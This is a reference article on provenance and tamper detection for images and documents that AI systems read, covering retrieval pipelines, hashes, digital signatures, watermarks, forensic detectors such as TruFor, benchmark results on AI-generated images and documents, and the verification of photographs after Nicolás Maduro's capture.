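# Provenance and tamper detection for images and documents ingested by AI systems

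## What it means for a file given to an AI system to be genuine

Provenance and tamper detection are two families of methods for checking whether a digital file is what it appears to be. Provenance methods record where a file came from and who has handled it. Tamper detection means examining the file for signs that someone altered it. Archivists, courts and banks worked out most of the ideas long before modern AI, first for paper and then for electronic records. The ideas matter again because AI systems now read files that other people supply, such as scanned invoices, photographs of damaged cars, court filings, X-rays and laboratory results. These systems usually answer as if the contents were genuine, so even a model that reads a page perfectly will repeat a number that someone has changed.

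### How files arrive

In the simplest case, a person uploads a file to a chat and asks about it. The system then usually has only the file and what the person says about it. An honest person may still upload a forgery they received from someone else.

In automated intake, an organisation's software receives documents in bulk and passes them to a model. Insurers do this with claims, employers with expense receipts, and hospitals with referral letters. The sender often stands to gain from the outcome, and the organisation may make a payment or book an appointment before any human has looked at the file.

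With retrieval, the person asking a question supplies no file at all. The system fetches material from a knowledge base, a collection that other people filled earlier, perhaps years earlier. The usual design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, divide into an indexing phase that runs in advance and a generation phase that runs when a question comes in. Together with the fuller account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the steps are these:

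1. Software converts each source document, such as a PDF or a web page, into plain text. It keeps some facts about the document alongside, for instance headings, dates and authorship.
2. It splits the text into short passages, or chunks, with small overlaps so that a sentence does not lose its context at a boundary.
3. An embedding model turns each chunk into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. A database stores the vectors. Many systems also keep a keyword index, which is better at finding exact strings such as a patient number.
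4. When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector, and the database returns the closest chunks. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors.
5. A slower and more accurate model reorders these candidates by relevance.
6. The language model receives the question and the best chunks, and writes an answer from them, ideally with a citation for each claim.
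7. The system logs the question, the chunks and the document versions, so that someone can later reconstruct what happened.

The whole sequence selects passages by relevance, and no step tests whether a passage is genuine. A fabricated passage on the right subject can therefore match the question as closely as a genuine one. *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (2026) documents an industrial system in which each retrieved chunk carries the identity of its source article and its position in that article. A reader can use this citation to find the article, but it is not evidence that the article was sound when it entered the collection.

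RAND's *Data Provenance*, a page of security guidance, suggests scoring sources by signals such as citation count, institutional affiliation and relevance to the topic. This should filter out many poor sources, but it would probably do little against a page forged under a respected hospital's letterhead, because the forgery would receive the hospital's score.

### Integrity, origin and truth

Suppose a laboratory measures the potassium in a patient's blood at 6.8 millimoles per litre. The usual range is roughly 3.5 to 5.0, and a level of 6.8 can stop the heart. The laboratory issues the result as a PDF. Before the PDF reaches an AI system that sorts referrals by urgency, someone changes the 6 to a 4. A level of 4.8 is normal and nothing on the page looks odd, so the system puts the patient in the routine queue.

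There are three things to ask about that file:

- **Integrity:** has it stayed unchanged since a stated moment? It has not, if the moment is the one at which the laboratory issued it.
- **Origin:** who or what made it, and with which device or program? The laboratory made the first version and an unknown editor made this one, although the letterhead still names the laboratory.
- **Truth:** is what it says so? The patient's potassium was not 4.8.

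In this example, the answers to all three questions are bad, so the questions are easy to confuse. Small changes to the example show that the answers can differ. If rough handling burst some red blood cells in the tube, they would leak potassium into the sample, and the analyser could read 6.8 for a patient whose real level is 4.5. The report would be unchanged and come from the laboratory, but it would be false. If the patient instead uploaded a phone photograph of a correct report, the number would be right, even though the laboratory did not make that file and it matches nothing in the laboratory's records.

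Archivists have long made this distinction. Duranti (2001), in *The Long-Term Preservation of Authentic Electronic Records*, separates a record's authenticity, which rests on its identity and integrity, from its reliability, meaning its trustworthiness "as a statement of fact". The record's creator is responsible for its reliability. Duranti (2004) assesses reliability by the record's completeness, its author's competence and the amount of control over how it was made. For the potassium report, that means looking at the laboratory's rules for handling tubes and checking odd results. Examining the PDF can't reveal those rules. The European Union's regulation on electronic identification, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, similarly defines the authentication of data as confirming its "origin and integrity", which doesn't cover whether the data is true.

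Duranti considers a record intact if its message is unaltered, even if some of the underlying bits have changed. Most computer checks are stricter. If a hospital re-saves a laboratory PDF in a newer format, these checks will flag the file as changed, even though an archivist would still consider it intact.

### What a hash and a signature prove

The strict check uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's bytes and that has the same length whatever the file's size. The *Secure Hash Standard* (2015), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies standard algorithms for detecting whether a message has changed since its fingerprint was computed. The check works because nobody can feasibly construct a file to match a fingerprint chosen in advance, or find two different files that share one. Changing the 6 to a 4 therefore produces a different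 hash, and a referral service that holds the hash of the original can detect the change immediately.

To check a PDF against its original hash, a service must have obtained that hash from a source that a forger cannot alter. If the hash travels in the same email as the PDF, the forger can change the PDF, compute a new hash and substitute it for the original. Anyone can compute a hash without a secret, so a matching hash is no evidence of who made the file.

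A digital signature adds a secret key. The laboratory generates a pair of mathematically related keys, keeps the private one to itself and publishes the other. To sign the report, its software hashes the PDF and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature, which it sends with the file. The recipient hashes the PDF again and runs a verification procedure on the new hash, the signature and the laboratory's public key. The check succeeds only if the file is the one the laboratory signed and the keys belong together. It fails on the report with the altered value, and the forger cannot produce a valid new signature without the private key. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), a signature gives the recipient assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and a way to detect any later change.

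The three inputs do not include the patient's blood. If a technician types 4.8 instead of 6.8 and the laboratory signs the report, verification will succeed, even ten years later. The report on the burst cells will also pass. Correcting the figure in the signed file would invalidate the signature, so the laboratory has to issue and sign a new report. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of these methods, states the general rule that validated provenance does not prove the content is true, and that how far to believe the content depends on how far one trusts the signer.

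### Certificates, timestamps, metadata and custody

A public key is only a number, so something has to connect it to the laboratory. Without that connection, NIST points out, anyone with a key pair could sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. A certification authority makes the connection by signing a certificate, which states that a particular public key belongs to a particular owner. The recipient then depends on the authority having checked that the statement is true.

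The recipient also depends on the laboratory having kept its private key secret. Anyone who steals the key can sign the altered potassium report as the laboratory. FADGI's *TCR4CAP* (2026), draft guidance on digital collections from a group of US federal agencies, notes that such forgeries pass standard validation until the authority revokes (withdraws) the certificate.

Revocation then casts doubt on every honest report that the laboratory signed with the same key. A trusted timestamp can restore confidence in those reports by letting a recipient confirm that their signatures existed before the revocation. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) describes the process. The laboratory sends the hash of the signed material to a timestamping authority, which adds the time from a reliable clock, signs the two together and returns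 the result. This does not help with forgeries that the thief signed and timestamped before anyone noticed the theft.

The timestamping authority receives only the document's hash, not the document. Under the protocol, it must not examine the hash beyond checking its length, and the timestamp must not identify the requester. A timestamp on the altered report is therefore good evidence that it existed on Tuesday, but not that it is unaltered.

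A file's metadata describes the file, including when it was created and with what software or camera. Ordinary metadata is unsigned, and anyone can rewrite it with free tools, so the creation date in an unsigned PDF is weak evidence of when the file was made. Software can instead sign the metadata together with the content, and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the best-known format for doing so.

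All of this concerns the file at particular moments, whereas a chain of custody records everyone who held or changed an item, and when, from collection to use. The potassium report might pass from the analyser to the laboratory's database, then to a clinic, the patient and the referral service. If each holder logs the file's hash on receiving it and again on sending it, the log shows who had the file when the 6 became a 4. A custody record can also start before the file exists, with the tube of blood, and may then reveal a swapped sample that no signature would.

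Duranti's project concluded that tight control over how people make and keep records protects authenticity over time better than digital authentication measures do. That finding concerns archives, which must convert old files to new formats, and conversion breaks digital signatures. It is less relevant to a referral service that handles week-old PDFs than to a knowledge base, where conversion is the first step.

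### Evidence attached beforehand and evidence inferred afterwards

The maker or an early holder of a file has to add signatures, timestamps or watermarks before any dispute arises. To watermark an image, an encoder changes its pixels too slightly for people to see, and a matching decoder can detect the changes later. Because the watermark is in the pixels, it can survive operations that strip signed metadata. The US Office of Research Integrity's *Forensic Tools for Content Provenance* reports that SynthID, Google's watermark for AI-generated images, withstands most cropping, heavy compression and even a screenshot.

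Watermark detection is probabilistic, and someone who learns the method may be able to forge or remove the mark. Young and colleagues also note a lack of robust techniques for purely black-and-white images, which include many scanned documents. A watermark from an AI image generator is evidence only of whether that generator, or another in the same scheme, made the picture. The potassium value was changed in an ordinary PDF editor, which leaves no such mark.

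The absence of metadata, a watermark or a signature is weak evidence about whether a file is genuine. Some platforms strip metadata from every file they handle, and FADGI cautions that the loss does not necessarily indicate a fake. The absence of a watermark does not show that a file is authentic either, as the Office of Research Integrity warns, because many generators add none. Checks of this kind also cannot distinguish an unsigned genuine report from an unsigned forgery.

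The remaining option for such files is forensics, which means inferring a file's history from its content. The pasted 4 may have slightly different noise or compression traces from the digits around it, and a trained detector may pick that up. Forensics doesn't require the maker to have done anything, so it may be the only check available for an unsigned upload or an anonymous expense receipt. But its conclusions can be wrong, and it depends on the edit having left a trace in the file. If the forger changes the value in the laboratory's database and the laboratory's own software then prints the PDF, the file contains no pasted digit to detect.

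Detection accuracy depends heavily on conditions. Young and colleagues guess that good proprietary detectors might reach about 95% accuracy on media from known AI generators when nobody is trying to fool them. They also cite research in which deliberate attacks reduced the share of deepfakes caught to below 70%, and in some cases below 30%. They think people come to trust detectors as they improve, and that a fake does the most harm when it gets past a detector people trust.

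### Measuring a detector

Sensitivity is the share of fakes a detector catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine items it wrongly flags. AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well a detector separates fakes from genuine items across all thresholds. An AUC of 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

Most detectors output a number, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a file counts as suspect. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files. AUC averages performance over all thresholds, so a detector with a high AUC can still perform badly at the threshold a clinic uses.

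The proportion of altered files also matters. If a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% checks 10,000 laboratory reports, of which 100 are altered, it flags 90 of the altered reports and 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Only about 15% of the flagged reports are altered, so a clinic that rejected every flagged report would turn away more than five genuine reports for each altered one.

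## Finding edits in a photograph: the TruFor detector

A photograph without a signature still contains evidence of how it was made. The sensor, JPEG compression and editing software all leave small regularities in the pixels. An edit often disturbs these regularities in one part of the picture, and forensic examiners look for that disturbance.

### Traces of cameras and software

The pixels on a camera's sensor are not equally sensitive to light. Manufacturing makes some of them slightly more responsive than their neighbours, and the pattern stays nearly the same for the life of the camera. The standard model of a photograph is

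I = I₀ + I₀K + Θ

Here I is the recorded image, I₀ is the image a perfect sensor would have recorded, K is the sensor's pattern and Θ is all other noise. Each is a grid with one number per pixel, and the multiplication is done pixel by pixel. If K = 0.01, a pixel that should read 200 will read 202, but one that should read 0 will still read 0. Black areas therefore hold no trace of the pattern. Overexposed areas don't either, because their pixels are already at the maximum value.

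To test whether a particular camera took a photograph, an examiner does the following:

1. Run a denoising filter F over the photograph and subtract the result: W = I − F(I). The residue W contains the sensor pattern, random noise and some leftover scene detail.
2. Do the same for several dozen photographs that the camera certainly took, and estimate its pattern as K̂ = Σ WₙIₙ / Σ Iₙ², where n runs over those photographs. The random noise largely cancels in the sum and the pattern remains.
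3. Compute the correlation ρ between W and I·K̂ for the questioned photograph, and compare it with a threshold set from pictures that other cameras took.

ρ may be small even for the right camera, but the test works because there are so many pixels. If the noise were independent from pixel to pixel, chance correlations over n pixels would have a standard deviation of about 1/√n. For a million pixels that is 0.001, so a ρ of 0.02 would be overwhelming evidence. To find a local edit, the examiner slides a small window across the picture, repeating the test at each position and looking for places where the expected pattern is missing. A window 128 pixels square has only 16,384 pixels, so the standard deviation rises to about 0.008, and a ρ of 0.02 is only about two and a half times that. Identifying the camera is therefore much easier than finding a small edit.

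A match is good evidence of origin, and if the pattern is missing from a region, that is evidence that someone replaced the region. But the examiner needs the camera or a set of its photographs, which an insurer looking at an uploaded picture rarely has. The two patterns must also line up pixel for pixel. Cropping, rotation and resizing break the alignment, although an examiner can search for the shift or scale that restores it. Strong compression and denoising weaken the pattern. Someone who has enough of the camera's photographs can also estimate its pattern, K, and add it to a forgery.

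A detector can find traces of repeated JPEG compression without reference photographs. JPEG cuts a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, divides the strength of each wave by a step size and rounds the result. If the first save uses a step of 5 for some wave, every strength for that wave becomes a multiple of 5, such as 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20. If a second save uses a step of 3, dividing those strengths by 3 and rounding gives 0, 2, 3, 5 and 7, and almost nothing lands on 1, 4 or 6. A histogram of the results then has regular gaps, which a single save would not produce.

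If someone opens a JPEG, pastes in an object and saves the picture again, the old background has these gaps. The object usually lacks them, because its earlier compression, if it had any, rarely lines up with the background's grid of blocks. An examiner can map the difference block by block. Double compression of the whole picture is much weaker evidence of tampering, since it happens whenever someone rotates a photograph or sends it through a chat app. The gaps fade if the last save is much coarser than the first, and resizing between saves disrupts the grid.

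A forger can also cover something with a patch from the same photograph, for instance by copying undamaged paint over a scratch on a car door. Examiners look for pairs of nearly identical patches. If many pairs are the same distance and direction apart, someone has probably copied a region. Brickwork, windows and printed letters repeat naturally, so they cause false alarms. Retouching or heavy compression makes real copies match less well.

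If the forger enlarges or rotates the patch, the software computes new pixels from old ones, which is called resampling. For example, doubling the width by linear interpolation makes every second pixel the average of its two neighbours. An examiner can predict each pixel from those around it and check whether the prediction errors rise and fall at regular intervals. Resizing the whole picture produces the same pattern everywhere, and later JPEG compression tends to hide the pattern.

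### How TruFor works

Each of these tests suits a particular kind of edit, but an examiner doesn't know in advance which kind to expect. *TruFor* (Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2022) combines a learned version of the traces left by the camera and software with the visible content of the picture.

The first of TruFor's neural networks turns the photograph into a noise fingerprint called Noiseprint++. This is a single-channel image of the same size, in which the scene is faint and the traces of processing are strong. The training material was 24,757 unedited photographs from 1,475 camera models. Software cut out patches of 64 by 64 pixels from copies that had gone through different combinations of resizing, compression and brightness or contrast changes, 512 combinations in all. Two patches counted as alike only if they shared a camera model, a position in the frame and an editing history.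 For each patch i, training minimised

−log [ Σ e^(−s(i,j)) over patches j like i  ÷  Σ e^(−s(i,j)) over all other patches j ]

where s(i,j) is the squared distance between the fingerprints of patches i and j. This quantity is small when like patches get nearly the same fingerprint and unlike patches get very different ones. The training therefore needed no forgeries at all. Noiseprint++ captures traces of a camera model, whereas K belongs to one individual camera, and so TruFor can examine a picture without any reference photographs. Because position counts, a patch that someone moved within the picture can also stand out.

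A second network then fuses the colour image with the fingerprint, using a parallel branch for each. At each of four stages, features from one branch adjust those from the other before the network merges them. In principle, this lets the network treat an oddity that follows the outline of a face differently from one scattered over leaves.

A decoder turns the merged features into the anomaly map, which gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1. This part did need forgeries for training, with the edited pixels marked. Edited pixels are usually a small minority, so training weighted errors on them five times as heavily as errors on untouched pixels.

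Untouched areas can also have unusual statistics, and a score based on the anomaly map alone would raise many false alarms. A further decoder therefore produces a confidence map. Its training target for pixel i was

tᵢ = (1 − gᵢ)(1 − aᵢ) + gᵢaᵢ

where aᵢ is the anomaly value and gᵢ is 1 for an edited pixel and 0 for an untouched one. If the anomaly map gives 0.9 to an untouched pixel, then t = 0.1, and training pushes the confidence there towards 0.1. On a new photograph nobody knows g, so the decoder has to estimate from the features where the anomaly map is likely to be wrong.

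TruFor computes the overall score last. It takes the average, the mean square and smoothed versions of the maximum and minimum of the anomaly map, weighting each pixel by its confidence so that a bright spot with low confidence adds little. It takes the same four statistics of the confidence map, and a small classifier turns the eight numbers into one score. Guillaro and colleagues advise users to look at the anomaly map only after the score has flagged a picture, because the map of an unflagged picture shows random variation. Giving every map to a language model would probably increase the risk that it describes edits nobody made.

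### The tests of 2022

Guillaro and colleagues compared TruFor with fourteen earlier methods on seven collections of real and edited photographs. TruFor had the highest average AUC, 85.7%, against 79.7% for the runner-up, CAT-Net v2. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, TruFor's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine pictures passed) was 78.1%, against 64.9%. Several of the earlier methods did no better than chance at that threshold, including ManTraNet, which had an accuracy of exactly 50% despite an AUC of 71.7%.

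TruFor's results varied considerably between collections, with an AUC of 98.4% on DSO-1 and 75.2% on pictures in which GLIDE, an early text-to-image model, had replaced an object. These tests are now mostly out of date, because GLIDE was the most modern editing tool in them.

The TruFor paper also tested the detector on resaved images. On 1,000 locally edited photographs, the AUC was 99.6% for the original files, 94.9% after resizing, and 74.0% after resizing and recompression. Accuracy on the resized and recompressed copies was 67.5%. A comparison of TruFor's parts suggests that performance fell because the fingerprint of invisible traces, TruFor's distinctive feature, helped mainly on files close to the original. The fingerprint's AUC on its own fell from 91.3% to 56.6%, close to chance. The AUC of a network that received only the colour image fell less, from 90.3% to 78.6%, and on the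 resized and recompressed copies it was higher than that of the network with both inputs.

TruFor also became less accurate on images that had passed through social networks. Guillaro and colleagues measured how well it outlined the edited region with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly marked pixels. On the DSO-1 dataset, the score was 0.93 for the original files, 0.69 after they were shared through Facebook and 0.47 after WhatsApp.

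### Why a wholly generated picture is a different problem

TruFor cannot detect fully generated images, as its designers acknowledge. It looks for a region whose history differs from that of the rest of the image. A fully generated image has the same history everywhere, so no region need stand out. A detector for such images has to recognise traces the generator left, or the lack of camera traces, without an untouched area for comparison.

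Modern editing tools blur this division. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of image generators, reports that current products let a user revise one region through conversation while the surroundings look the same. The pixels in those surroundings may still change. *Beyond Real or Fake* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between camera traces and the coherence of the scene as evidence. In its scheme, a local edit by generative AI disrupts the scene's coherence in one place but disturbs the camera traces across the whole image. If that is right, a method like TruFor should work less well on such edits, because re-rendering the whole picture removes much of the contrast it relies on. The contrast should return if the forger cuts out the new object and pastes it into the original file.

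The two kinds of evidence also help with edits that matter less. Someone may use AI to change the colour balance of a photograph of a damaged car without altering the damage. This destroys camera traces, but the picture still supports the claim, and a bare verdict of "fake" would mislead the insurer. Li, Wang and colleagues built 2CAP, which sorts pictures into camera-captured, retouched, locally tampered and fully synthetic. It had the best overall AUC of the methods they compared and detected AI retouching that existing methods missed. However, all the retouched pictures came from one dataset, made with one family of tools, so 2CAP may have succeeded partly by recognising those tools. The categories also describe how a picture was processed, which doesn't establish whether the car is really damaged.

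### What resaving does to detectors of generated images

In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) built AIGIBench, a benchmark that tests detectors of generated images under harder conditions than their designers used. They retrained eleven detectors on the same 144,000 images and tested them on 25 sets, each with equal numbers of real and fake images.

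The results were uneven even on clean files. The most accurate detector, SAFE, passed 96.8% of real pictures and caught 63.0% of fakes. It caught nearly all the images generated by FLUX.1-dev but 1.8% of those generated by DALL-E 3. It caught 16.4% of the fakes that the team collected from social networks.

Compression then nearly wiped out detection for most of them. These are the results for four of the detectors before and after the team saved the test pictures as JPEGs at quality 50:

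| Detector | Fakes caught, clean | Fakes caught, JPEG | Real pictures passed, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 63.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| AIDE | 67.0% | 1.5% | 98.9% |
| NPR | 41.9% | 0.2% | 100.0% |
| CLIPDetection | 71.5% | 33.0% | 91.1% |

Nine of the eleven detectors ended within two percentage points of 50% accuracy, which is what a program would score if it called every picture real. A user would see few false alarms and might conclude that the detector was working.

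One possible cause is the training data. If the real pictures in a training set are mostly JPEGs and the generated ones are not, a detector can learn to treat compression as a sign of a real photograph. Compression probably also removes the fine detail in which generators leave their traces.

Quality 50 is a harsh setting, well below what most cameras use. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing AIGIBench, that many detectors fall to nearly 50% accuracy even at quality 95, mild compression that few people would notice. The percentages in the table come from the quality 50 test, so they don't measure the effect of a mild resave.

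Fu and colleagues tested six newer detectors, chosen for their relative robustness, on files saved at quality 95. They took 545 ordinary photographs, had several generators re-create each one, and set every detector's threshold so that it passed 95% of the real pictures. The best detector, DDA, caught 72.7% of the fakes. B-Free, a 2025 detector from Guillaro's group, caught 65.3%, and the weakest, Effort, caught 2.9%. All six were worse at telling real pictures from generated ones, as measured by AUC, when the pictures showed documents. Fakes that stayed close to the source photograph were often harder to catch. DDA caught 40.6% of fakes when FLUX.1-dev changed the picture only slightly and 63.3% when it redrew almost everything.

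Detectors have improved since those in AIGIBench, though the two tests used different pictures, so their results can't be compared directly. A detector that misses more than a quarter of fakes at a 5% false-alarm rate may be useful for choosing which claims a person should look at, but it would be a poor basis for accepting a picture as genuine.

Resizing matters even when nobody intends to hide anything, because many detectors accept only one input size. When Li, Yan and colleagues cropped pictures to fit, the SAFE detector correctly identified 96.8% of the real ones. When they resized the pictures instead, it identified only 63.3%, wrongly flagging more than a third as fake. The share of fakes it caught hardly changed. Resizing recomputes every pixel, whereas cropping leaves the remaining pixels unchanged. Many AI services also shrink an uploaded image before the model reads it, so a forensic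 check has to run on the file as it arrived.

A screenshot usually combines several of these changes. The device displays the picture at a new size, captures the displayed pixels and saves them in a new file, which a chat app may compress again. This processing applies to both an edited region and its surroundings, and it makes the older difference between them fainter. A screenshot of a genuine photograph may also have lost most of its camera traces, so their absence is only weak evidence of editing.

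Photographing a screen or printout makes the examiner's job even harder, because the new photograph has authentic sensor noise throughout, even if the original picture came from a generator. A sensor-noise test would correctly identify the phone that took the copy, but not the source of the original.

### The photographs of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in Caracas. Pictures that seemed to show him in custody spread within hours, and the New York Times had to decide whether to print any of them. It examined three and could not verify one before its deadline, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Maduro photos show the challenge of determining whether evidence is AI generated*.

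Meaghan Looram, the newspaper's director of photography, described the examination in a column the next day. CounterPunch's commentary *On Seeing the Photo of Nicolás Maduro Aboard the U.S.S. Iwo Jima* (2026) recounts what she wrote. The Times had no foolproof way to tell whether a picture was real or AI-generated. One picture showed Maduro in a white suit, sitting in an aircraft among servicemen. The analysts distrusted its two rows of windows, which matched no aircraft they could identify. In another, he wore different clothes as men in fatigues, one with "DEA" on his uniform, led him away from a plane. The Times printed neither picture. Brasil 247's opinion column *A foto de Maduro no navio e a fabricação da verdade* adds that the editors used AI detection tools and consulted misinformation experts.

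Looram's reasons came from the content of the pictures, namely the windows and the clothes. Such clues can justify holding a picture back, but they are weak proof of forgery, because a prisoner can change clothes and an analyst may not know every aircraft. Detection software can't dependably settle the question either. CBS News' *Altered and misleading images proliferate on social media after Maduro's capture* reports that AI detection tools, which its journalists ran on some of the circulating images, are useful for flagging suspect pictures but sometimes inconsistent or inaccurate. McCarthy Tétrault tried detection software on an image it already knew to be AI-generated. The software alone gave inconclusive results, and the firm became more confident only after forensic experts had also studied the image.

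The "DEA" picture did turn out to be fake, but most of the evidence came too late for the Times. PolitiFact's *AI-generated images and clips shared after Maduro’s capture* reports that an X user said on 5 January that he had made it with AI. PolitiFact also found uncropped copies with Google's SynthID watermark. Full Fact's *Viral image of Nicolás Maduro being led away from plane isn’t real* describes several nearly identical copies. Some triggered Google's watermark check but others did not, possibly because people had cropped, filtered or screenshotted them. An organisation that relied on this check would have had no warning about the copies that did not trigger it. Full Fact linked those copies to the rest by their visual similarity, and compared them with genuine footage of Maduro's arrival, in which the people around him wore black jackets.

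President Trump posted the remaining picture on Truth Social, saying it showed Maduro aboard the USS Iwo Jima. It was of poor quality, someone had evidently cropped it, and it may have been a photograph of a printout or a screen. It was very poor material for pixel forensics, and its integrity was plainly in doubt. Yet CounterPunch reports that it is authentic by all accounts, and that a slightly larger version has since appeared elsewhere. The Times printed it before anyone knew that. Its editors reasoned that the president's endorsement was news even if the picture was fake, so they needed to establish only who had posted it.

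## AI-made receipts, invoices and certificates: the AIGDoc tests

Receipts, invoices and certificates often reach an AI system as scans or phone photographs, so detectors built for photographs can examine them too, but these detectors usually do worse on documents. Most of a page is blank paper, which holds few traces for a detector to find, and a single digit may determine the payment.

### Changing a field and generating a page

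A forger can change one field on a real page, such as the total on a restaurant bill, or have an image generator draw the whole page. The altered bill came from the restaurant but has lost its integrity. A generated page has no original, so a test should check where it came from.

*Leveraging Contrastive Learning for a Similarity-Guided Tampered Document Data Generation Pipeline* (Dhouib, Vanier and colleagues, 2026) lists the conventional ways to change a field: copying text from elsewhere on the page, pasting it from another document, typing new text, filling in the background over old text, and covering text with a blank patch. Each method puts new pixels beside old ones with a different history. The join often has a sharp edge, a clipped character or a break in the fine texture of the paper, and many document detectors look for such breaks.

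An editing model draws new characters in the same font, size and colour as those around the field, and continues the background across the join. Fu and colleagues point out that this can remove the sharp boundaries that older detectors rely on. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AIForge-Doc*, add that such an edit contains no duplicated patch for a copy detector to find, and that its noise closely matches the surrounding noise. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of forged identity documents, mentions residual patterns in the local noise that may survive, although good reprinting and lamination can suppress some of them.

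Image generators can now also produce a full page of legible text. *FVH-Bench* (2026), a safety test for them, includes a water-quality certificate made with OpenAI's GPT Image 2. The certificate marks samples as passing even though some printed measurements exceed the printed limits. A reader can catch this without forensic tools by comparing the numbers, but software that extracts only the word "pass" will miss it. Comparing the numbers would not help if a more careful forger had also changed the measurements to fall within the limits.

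### The same generators on photographs and documents

The tests on 545 ordinary photographs described earlier were half of AIGDoc-Pilot, a controlled study that Fu and colleagues published in September 2026. The other half used 545 photographed documents, including books, receipts and tickets, with the same generators and compression, and again with thresholds that passed 95% of genuine images. The team left out screenshots and electronic documents so that every genuine image came from a camera. The table gives the AUC and the average share of fakes caught over ten generator settings.

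| Detector | Fakes caught, photographs | Fakes caught, documents | AUC, photographs | AUC, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDA | 72.7% | 59.4% | 92.5% | 86.8% |
| B-Free | 65.3% | 51.5% | 88.1% | 84.2% |
| MIRROR | 56.2% | 49.4% | 81.8% | 78.1% |
| OmniAID | 38.0% | 29.5% | 74.8% | 62.0% |
| DRCT | 14.4% | 19.0% | 69.8% | 68.4% |
| Effort | 2.9% | 5.3% | 55.7% | 40.5% |

AUC fell by about seven points on average. DRCT and Effort caught slightly more fakes among documents, but they caught so few of either kind that the difference hardly matters. Effort's AUC of 40.5% is worse than chance, meaning it tended to give genuine documents higher fake scores than generated ones.

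Something about documents themselves seems to hide the traces of AI generation. At the strongest setting of the FLUX.1-dev generator, which redraws almost everything, MIRROR caught 90.3% of the photographs but only 55.4% of the documents. This counts against the explanation that re-created documents are harder to detect because they stay closer to their sources than re-created photographs do.

DDA's average of 59.4% also covers a wide range. It caught 95.2% of the documents that had only passed through the compression stage of Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older generator that many detectors were trained on, but only 22.9% of those that FLUX.1-dev had changed slightly. A company that receives mostly slightly changed documents like these should expect a detection rate far below the average.

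### Blank paper and dense text

Many detectors examine only a small square from the middle of an image. To test whether the choice of square matters, Fu and colleagues cut 25 squares in a five-by-five grid from each generated image and compared the highest fake score with the score of the central square. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap was 0.241 for photographs and 0.327 for documents. For MIRROR on documents it was 0.465, enough to change a verdict. Detectors could use the highest of the 25 scores instead, but that would also raise the scores of genuine pages, so the threshold would have to rise too.

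This is probably because blank paper has little of the fine detail that holds a generator's traces. On a page, that detail is mostly at the edges of letters. The team tested this by sorting squares by how much text they contained, with the detectors again set to pass 95% of genuine squares. DDA caught 44.6% of fakes from squares without text and 63.1% from those with the most text, while B-Free caught 42.7% and 58.5%. Of the five detectors in this test, only OmniAID showed no such gain.

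An earlier benchmark, TextFake, had found instead that accuracy fell as text became denser. Fu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to thresholds. B-Free needed a threshold of 0.779 to pass 95% of genuine squares with no text, but 0.214 for those with the most text. Dense text lowers the scores of both genuine and fake images, so a detector with a fixed threshold of 0.5 misses fakes that it could have separated from genuine pages with a lower threshold.

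### The full AIGDoc set

AIGDoc is larger and closer to real forgery. It has 27,000 AI-generated or AI-edited images in 17 subsets, and each subset also includes an equal number of genuine images. In five subsets, generators produced whole pages from detailed descriptions of real documents. In ten, editing models changed amounts, dates or key terms on photographed pages. The other two contain edits to born-digital documents, which never existed on paper.

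Chance accuracy is 50% here, and none of the nine published detectors averaged much above 70%. These are the results for the three best, followed by three versions of a detector that Fu and colleagues trained themselves:

| Detector | Average, all 17 subsets | Whole pages by GPT Image 2 | Photographed pages edited by Nano Banana 2 | Born-digital pages edited by Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
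| PROBE | 70.2% | 51.2% | 50.4% | 36.1% |
| B-Free | 66.7% | 51.3% | 49.0% | 17.5% |
| DDA | 66.1% | 47.0% | 50.8% | 24.6% |
| New detector, central square | 69.5% | 49.4% | 50.2% | 49.5% |
| New detector, densest text | 79.1% | 59.7% | 57.4% | 50.1% |
| New detector, densest text, trained on documents | 85.3% | 83.9% | 60.6% | 50.0% |

The averages include near-total failures on products from OpenAI and Google (Nano Banana 2 is Google's). Effort, which was very weak in the pilot, was the best published detector on GPT Image 2 pages, at 74.2%. This suggests that a detector's rank on one generator is a poor predictor of its rank on another.

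B-Free's 17.5% accuracy on born-digital pages is well below the 50% expected from guessing. The test had equal numbers of genuine and fake pages, so the share of genuine pages passed and the share of fakes caught add up to only 35%. B-Free must therefore have flagged at least 65% of the genuine pages as fake. It was trained on photos, and a page exported straight from software has no camera traces.

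The new detector learned from real images, each paired with a copy that had gone through Stable Diffusion 2.1's compression stage. The two look nearly the same, so the detector has to learn the traces that stage leaves instead of the subject. Examining the area with the densest text instead of the central square added 9.6 points to its average accuracy. Replacing ordinary training photographs with 46,000 photographed documents added another 6.2. The gain on GPT Image 2 pages was much larger, from 59.7% to 83.9%, but the detector stayed close to chance on Nano Banana 2's edits.

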